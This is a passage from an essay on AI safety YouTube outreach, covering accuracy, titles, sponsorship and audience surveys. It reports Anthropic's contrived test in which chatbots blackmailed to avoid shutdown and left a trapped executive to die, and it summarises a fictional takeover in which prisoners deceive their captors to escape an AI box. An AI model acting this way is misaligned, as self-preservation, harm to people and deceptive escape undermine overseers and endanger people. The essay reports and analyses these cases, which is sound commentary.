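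The changes probably overstate the videos' effect. There was no control group, and people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked about extinction. Some may also have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for. The scoring made this worse because, as Vasco Grilo pointed out in a comment on Otto's summary, it counted any increase in someone's estimate as a success and any decrease as no effect. Random increases between the two answers would therefore also count as successes. Another commenter, Peter Wildeford, warned that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated.

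It is also unclear how long the changes lasted. The Observatory's founder, commenting on Chen and Abramovitch's study, claimed an "average persistent conversion rate" of 22% and about 1.8 million people converted in total. But the first study did not measure duration, and the second looked only at short-term effects. The 22% may assume that about half of the effect persisted, as in earlier research Otto cites, since half of 40% is 20%. The 1.8 million depends largely on newspaper circulation figures, which the founder thought might be too high. Both figures also count anyone who ranked AI higher on a list of dangers as converted, which is a much smaller step than applying for a job in the field.

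### Is awareness still scarce?

When the Existential Risk Observatory began, few people thought of AI as a threat to humanity. Before seeing any video or article, 6.9% of its survey participants in December 2022 named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, and 12.3% did so in April 2023. A later survey of 300 people put the figure at 24% (*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*), and the group reported 34% in 2026. It suggested that news coverage of ChatGPT explained the early rise. The surveys do not show whether explainers contributed.

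People express much more concern about AI when asked about it directly. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. A month earlier, 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. By contrast, about a third of Americans think of AI on their own when the subject is extinction. Both kinds of result can be right, because the samples differ and it is easier to agree that a danger is worrying than to think of it unprompted.

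Wiblin argued from polls like these in November 2026 that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want AI developed more carefully, but that it "isn't yet extremely important to them". Politicians fear public opinion, he says, so governments would act if they knew the issue was among voters' top priorities. He therefore wants worried people to tell their friends, post about it and contact their representatives. If he is right, a video that introduces the risk to strangers is worth less than it was in 2022, and one that gets people to act is worth more. He also suggests three videos to send to friends, from *The Ezra Klein Show*, the animation channel Kurzgesagt and the 80,000 Hours podcast, but none by Miles or Rational Animations.

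Existential risk may be the wrong subject for mobilizing the wider public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. This is awkward for projects built around extinction, such as AISafety.info, but it matters less for recruiting researchers, because an argument that doesn't move most voters may still persuade the few hundred people who could do the work.

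The information potential recruits lack may also differ from what voters lack. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* describes Vael Gates's interviews with almost 100 AI researchers, only 39% of whom had heard of AI alignment. The interviews took place before the surge of attention after ChatGPT, and the share is probably much higher now. But the 2021 questionnaire reached people who already cared, and the former AI Safety Support employee recalled that many of them, somewhere between 20% and 70%, wanted help that already existed without knowing it did. A video could have helped them just by telling them where to find it.

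## What accuracy costs in reach

Checking a script takes time, and a frightening title can draw more viewers than a careful one. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted those drawbacks when it funded Robert Miles. Oliver Habryka gave the reasons in the fund's 2020 grant report, repeating a case he had made for an earlier grant. Miles presents alignment as a computer science problem, so programmers can see how it relates to their own work. He does not sort researchers into good and bad camps. He asks people at organizations like DeepMind and MIRI which ideas need a better explanation, and he tries to interest future researchers rather than reach the largest possible audience.

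Habryka called the explanations "simple and accurate". That was his own judgment, and he did not report having anyone check the videos.

Habryka worried that fast growth might harm the field, partly because bad ideas might become more popular. Careful videos reduce that risk, since fewer viewers come away with a garbled version of the problem. They do little to help coordination, which gets harder with every newcomer, however well informed. On coordination, Habryka relied on Miles to change course if outreach turned out to be harmful.

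One critic of the grant objected that Miles made so few videos, counting four on his channel in the previous twelve months and three on Computerphile. Miles also recorded a podcast of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research, but the critic thought that reading it aloud took little effort. The critic asked whether the fund could find someone equally good at explaining fairly basic concepts who would make many more videos.

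An employee of EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, expected most YouTubers to distort and oversimplify so often that their videos might do more harm than good. He added that the fund chose among the applications it received, so it had no reason to turn Miles down just because a better candidate might exist. The critic admitted he might be underestimating the work involved but was not entirely convinced.

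At seven videos a year, the $60,000 grant would come to about $8,600 a video, though it also paid Miles to help AI safety organizations with their media work. Neither side had evidence that a faster presenter would make more mistakes.

In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Miles told Shapira that a presenter can simplify a great deal without saying anything false, and that he cannot bring himself to say a false sentence in a video. But a video can meet that standard and still leave out a lot.

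### The stamp collector

In Miles's 2015 thought experiment, a hobbyist builds a machine with an internet connection and an extremely accurate model of the world. The machine works in three steps:

1. It considers every sequence of data it could send over the internet in the next year.
2. For each sequence, it predicts how many stamps its owner would have at the end of the year.
3. It sends the sequence with the highest number.

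Most sequences are gibberish and bring in no stamps. Some place sensible bids on an auction site, as the owner intended. Persuading other collectors to give up their stamps would bring in more, and taking over the world's printers would bring in more still. The paper would eventually run out, but people, like stamps, consist mainly of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, so the plan that yields the most stamps turns everyone into stamps.

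The machine chooses the action that it predicts will lead to the most stamps. Its goal doesn't include human lives, so it would sacrifice any number of them for one more stamp. It would do this without hating anyone, and the deaths would be a side effect, meaning damage to something the goal leaves out. A less capable machine would do no harm because it would never find a better option than the auction site. A visitor asked AISafety.info's chatbot why a superintelligent AI would not simply change its objective. In this example, the machine has no reason to do so because caring about something else would lead to fewer stamps.

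The example leaves out how developers make current AI systems. They train a language model to predict text, then train it further by rewarding the answers and actions they prefer. They do not write a goal like S into the program, so nobody can look up the model's goals in its code. The model has also learned from a great deal of text about what people want when they ask for stamps, and would probably suggest the auction site. No computer could compare every possible message.

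A viewer who knows only the stamp collector thought experiment might conclude that chatbots have solved the problem. The coin experiment Miles covered later is closer to the present concern, because the training looked successful until the researchers moved the coin.

### *That Alien Message*

Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* covers a different part of the argument. In the original story, the fast-thinking civilization is an unusually clever humanity, which notices the stars flashing in a pattern. Over generations, people work out that the flashes are pictures from aliens, and that humanity lives inside the aliens' computer. The aliens are not very intelligent, and only three days pass for them in half a billion human years. People study alien psychology, talk their way onto the alien internet, and trick somebody into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines, all without the aliens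 suspecting anything.

The story shows a takeover from the prisoners' side, so viewers can see how many chances the guards give without noticing. This challenges the common assumption that humans could keep a superintelligent AI locked in a computer and switch it off if it misbehaved. A lecture could make the same point, but viewers would feel it less.

The story does not explain why an AI would want to escape. Its prisoners are human, and they worry for ordinary human reasons about strangers who could switch them off. The story also assumes they have an enormous advantage in speed and intelligence, then has them work out much of an alien physics from a few pictures. A skeptic could reply that real scientists also need experiments, which take time however fast one thinks.

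The stamp collector video has the opposite gap. Miles explains why the machine's goal is dangerous but assumes the machine is clever enough to carry out its plan. Someone who watched both videos would get more of the argument than from either one alone.

### Story and polish

AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel, avoids pure explainers and looks for stories it can explain technical points through. The team had planned something closer to the news site Vox's explainers, but its producer came from film, and Chana Messinger called the cinematic result "kind of a lucky accident". She also credited a strong opening, an emotional ending and citations of serious researchers. The team tested titles and thumbnails with a YouTube feature that shows different versions to different viewers. Messinger called this crucial, though she found that "grabby" words did not necessarily do better.

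The team wants views but also works to keep its films accurate. Scripts take three to four weeks, outside volunteers comment on drafts, and technical advisers must approve the film before launch.

The film about AI 2027 received 97.3% positive ratings from viewers. Critics in the comments called it speculative and alarmist, disliked its framing of the United States against China, or thought it credulous to believe that language models could ever become superintelligent. That last complaint has looked weaker as the models have improved. The MechaHitler film also drew accusations of fear-mongering, and some viewers found it too soft on Musk while others found it too hard. Complaints from both sides do not show that a film is accurate, although Messinger took the balance as a good sign.

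The blogger Matt Reardon made a more serious criticism, that the AI 2027 film does not make an argument. A scenario can show how one event might lead to another without giving much reason to expect the whole sequence. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of happening, even if every step seems convincing. The film may still persuade people to read the forecast behind it, where they can look for the missing reasons.

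Reardon thought the second film did better, although it drew less than a third as many views. Its average viewer watched 35% of it, or about 13.5 minutes, compared with 29%, or about 10 minutes, for the first film. People who saw its title and thumbnail were also more likely to click. The films differed more in sharing. Links from outside YouTube brought 4% of the first film's traffic and 1.1% of the second's.

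AI 2027 seems to attract viewers whoever covers it, so it would be wrong to blame the missing views on making a better argument. A BBC World Service video on the scenario was an outlier success, and one by a YouTuber called Mithuna did 8.1 times as well as her average.

### Titles that mislead without lying

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* has a clearer example of a dramatic choice attracting more viewers. Drew Spartz of AI Species made a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

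Only the title changed, so this is a better test than comparing two films. But it is a single case, which Spartz picked because it worked, and YouTube might have started recommending the video anyway.

The detail came from a real but deliberately contrived test, in which many models cancelled an emergency alert and left a trapped executive to die. A viewer who sees only the video's title learns nothing about that setup.

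Another number from the same research similarly lost its context in headlines and short clips. 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article about who profits from anxiety over AI, recounts that two models resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had closed off almost every legitimate way for the models to protect themselves. When there was no threat of shutdown and no conflict with the company's goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone. Anthropic also said in 2025 that it had never seen such behavior in real use.

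The experiment still matters, because a test under pressure can reveal a tendency that does not appear in ordinary use. But anyone who takes 96% to be the rate at which chatbots blackmail people is mistaken, and Miles's rule against false sentences would not prevent that mistake, because the figure itself is accurate.

### Sponsored videos

An organization can also pay to reach another channel's audience. The videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode that ControlAI sponsored on SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, drew 1.8 million.

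Funding from a campaign group doesn't necessarily make a video less accurate, since an experienced science presenter may explain the subject better than the group would. But viewers have a harder time telling who chose the message. A blogger at fromjason.xyz objects that ControlAI financed *We've Lost Control of AI* and that Green recommends ControlAI at the end. The blogger argues that an ordinary sponsor buys an advertisement in a video the channel would have made anyway.

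Green told the newspaper that he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions, and pointed to his unsponsored interviews with people on different sides. His own inclination is that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", which might surprise viewers of the sponsored episode, though he added that he takes the other views seriously.

#### Briefs, training and advice

Other groups pay or train creators to cover AI themselves. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. In October the Center for AI Safety (2026), a nonprofit, launched three initiatives aimed at creators and the music industry. A proposal on Manifund would give creators written briefs on topics from AI safety organizations, with some quality control.

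The first 11 fellows of the Frame Fellowship, a San Francisco program for creators, made more than 260 pieces in eight weeks and drew an estimated 7 million views, according to Frame's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. That is about three pieces per fellow per week, compared with the seven videos a year that worried Miles's critic. Most of the fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. Miles was one of their mentors, which may have helped them avoid mistakes, but nobody seems to have published a check of the videos' accuracy.

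A French group, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), advises established YouTubers. In its funding request, *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, CeSIA warns that frightening people can paralyze them unless the video also offers something to do. It says it steered a video by the YouTuber Ego away from too bleak a message. One of the videos it advised on passed 4 million views, so expert advice doesn't have to keep a video from reaching a large audience. This is CeSIA's own account, though, and a group asking for funding would naturally pick its biggest success.

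Grants can also protect a creator from the pressure to chase views. Petr Lebedev, who runs the channel SciencePetr, warned in a funding request that if he followed only the incentives to get views, his channel would lose the seriousness that made it worth funding. He had received $35,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $120,000 from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. The BlueDot money was for three videos promoting those courses, so it relieved the pressure to chase views but gave him a client to satisfy.

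#### Hossenfelder's offer

In September 2026, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said she had turned down payment for telling viewers that AI would kill everyone. According to 虎嗅网, a lobbying firm that would not name its funder offered her a large fee. The firm had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and decided how frightened she should look, and she could change very little.

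*Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, responded that such an offer would be reasonable for some channels. It attributes the approach to effective altruists and compares their grants to the foundation money behind children's public television. The blogger argues that a funder can pay educators to cover a topic without corrupting their judgment, because they teach established material, but that Hossenfelder is a poor choice because her viewers follow her for her own assessment of disputed ideas. Neither account gives the firm's side.

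The comparison works for a video explaining what instrumental convergence means. It works less well for one about how likely AI is to kill everyone, because experts disagree about that and nobody disagrees about the alphabet. How much control the funder has also matters. Miles's funders also worry about AI, but he held his views before they paid him and writes his own scripts. Viewers have much more reason to be suspicious when a presenter is paid to perform somebody else's script, including the facial expressions it specifies.

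Viewers can allow for a sponsor's influence only if they know about the sponsor. YouTube requires creators to declare videos that a third party has wholly or partly financed, and labels those videos as paid promotion. The US Federal Trade Commission's guides call for clear disclosure when an advertiser pays for an endorsement, but the commission wrote them mainly for products and services. A paid video for a course fits the guides easily, but one that promotes a belief about AI is harder to classify. Even with a proper label, viewers can't tell who wrote the script. Hossenfelder said that most creators never disclose deals like the one she refused, though 虎嗅网 gives no figures.

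Opponents of AI regulation also pay for videos. Build American AI, an advocacy group, offered TikTok creators $5,000 per video to tell viewers that safety rules would make the United States lose the technology race.

### Does a calm voice convey the danger?

Miles has his own doubts about whether his delivery suits the subject. Shapira told him that people discuss their possible extinction as if it were an interesting research paper. Miles agreed that there was something wrong with that and was surprised that more people were not "running in circles". But he said he does not feel emotions very strongly, and when he once tried to connect with the danger emotionally, he found it paralyzing. He did not want viewers to conclude from his calm that everything was fine.

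He still thinks calm suits him, because many of his listeners would not have listened to someone shouting. Protest slogans also bother him. He said his own placard would be "mostly footnote", since a line short enough to chant usually has to be "not quite true".

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, found that technical terms meant nothing to strangers in bars and airports, but telling them "I think we might all die" made them want to hear more. A blunt sentence can accurately state what someone believes. But Ladish can explain himself immediately in conversation, while many people who see a video's title never click through to the explanation.

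Habryka had praised Miles for keeping AI safety out of politics, but Miles has become "a little bit more political" and makes more videos about arguments he thinks are wrong. He told Shapira that technical questions still interest him most but may no longer be the most useful ones to discuss. Like the AISafety.info team, he worries about people who absorb only half the message and try to build AI faster. Louder warnings could produce more of them.

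Miles would prefer that other people do the shouting, so that he can disagree when they exaggerate and back them up when they don't. That would help viewers who follow both him and them, but a video with "murder" in the title may reach millions of people who have never heard of him.
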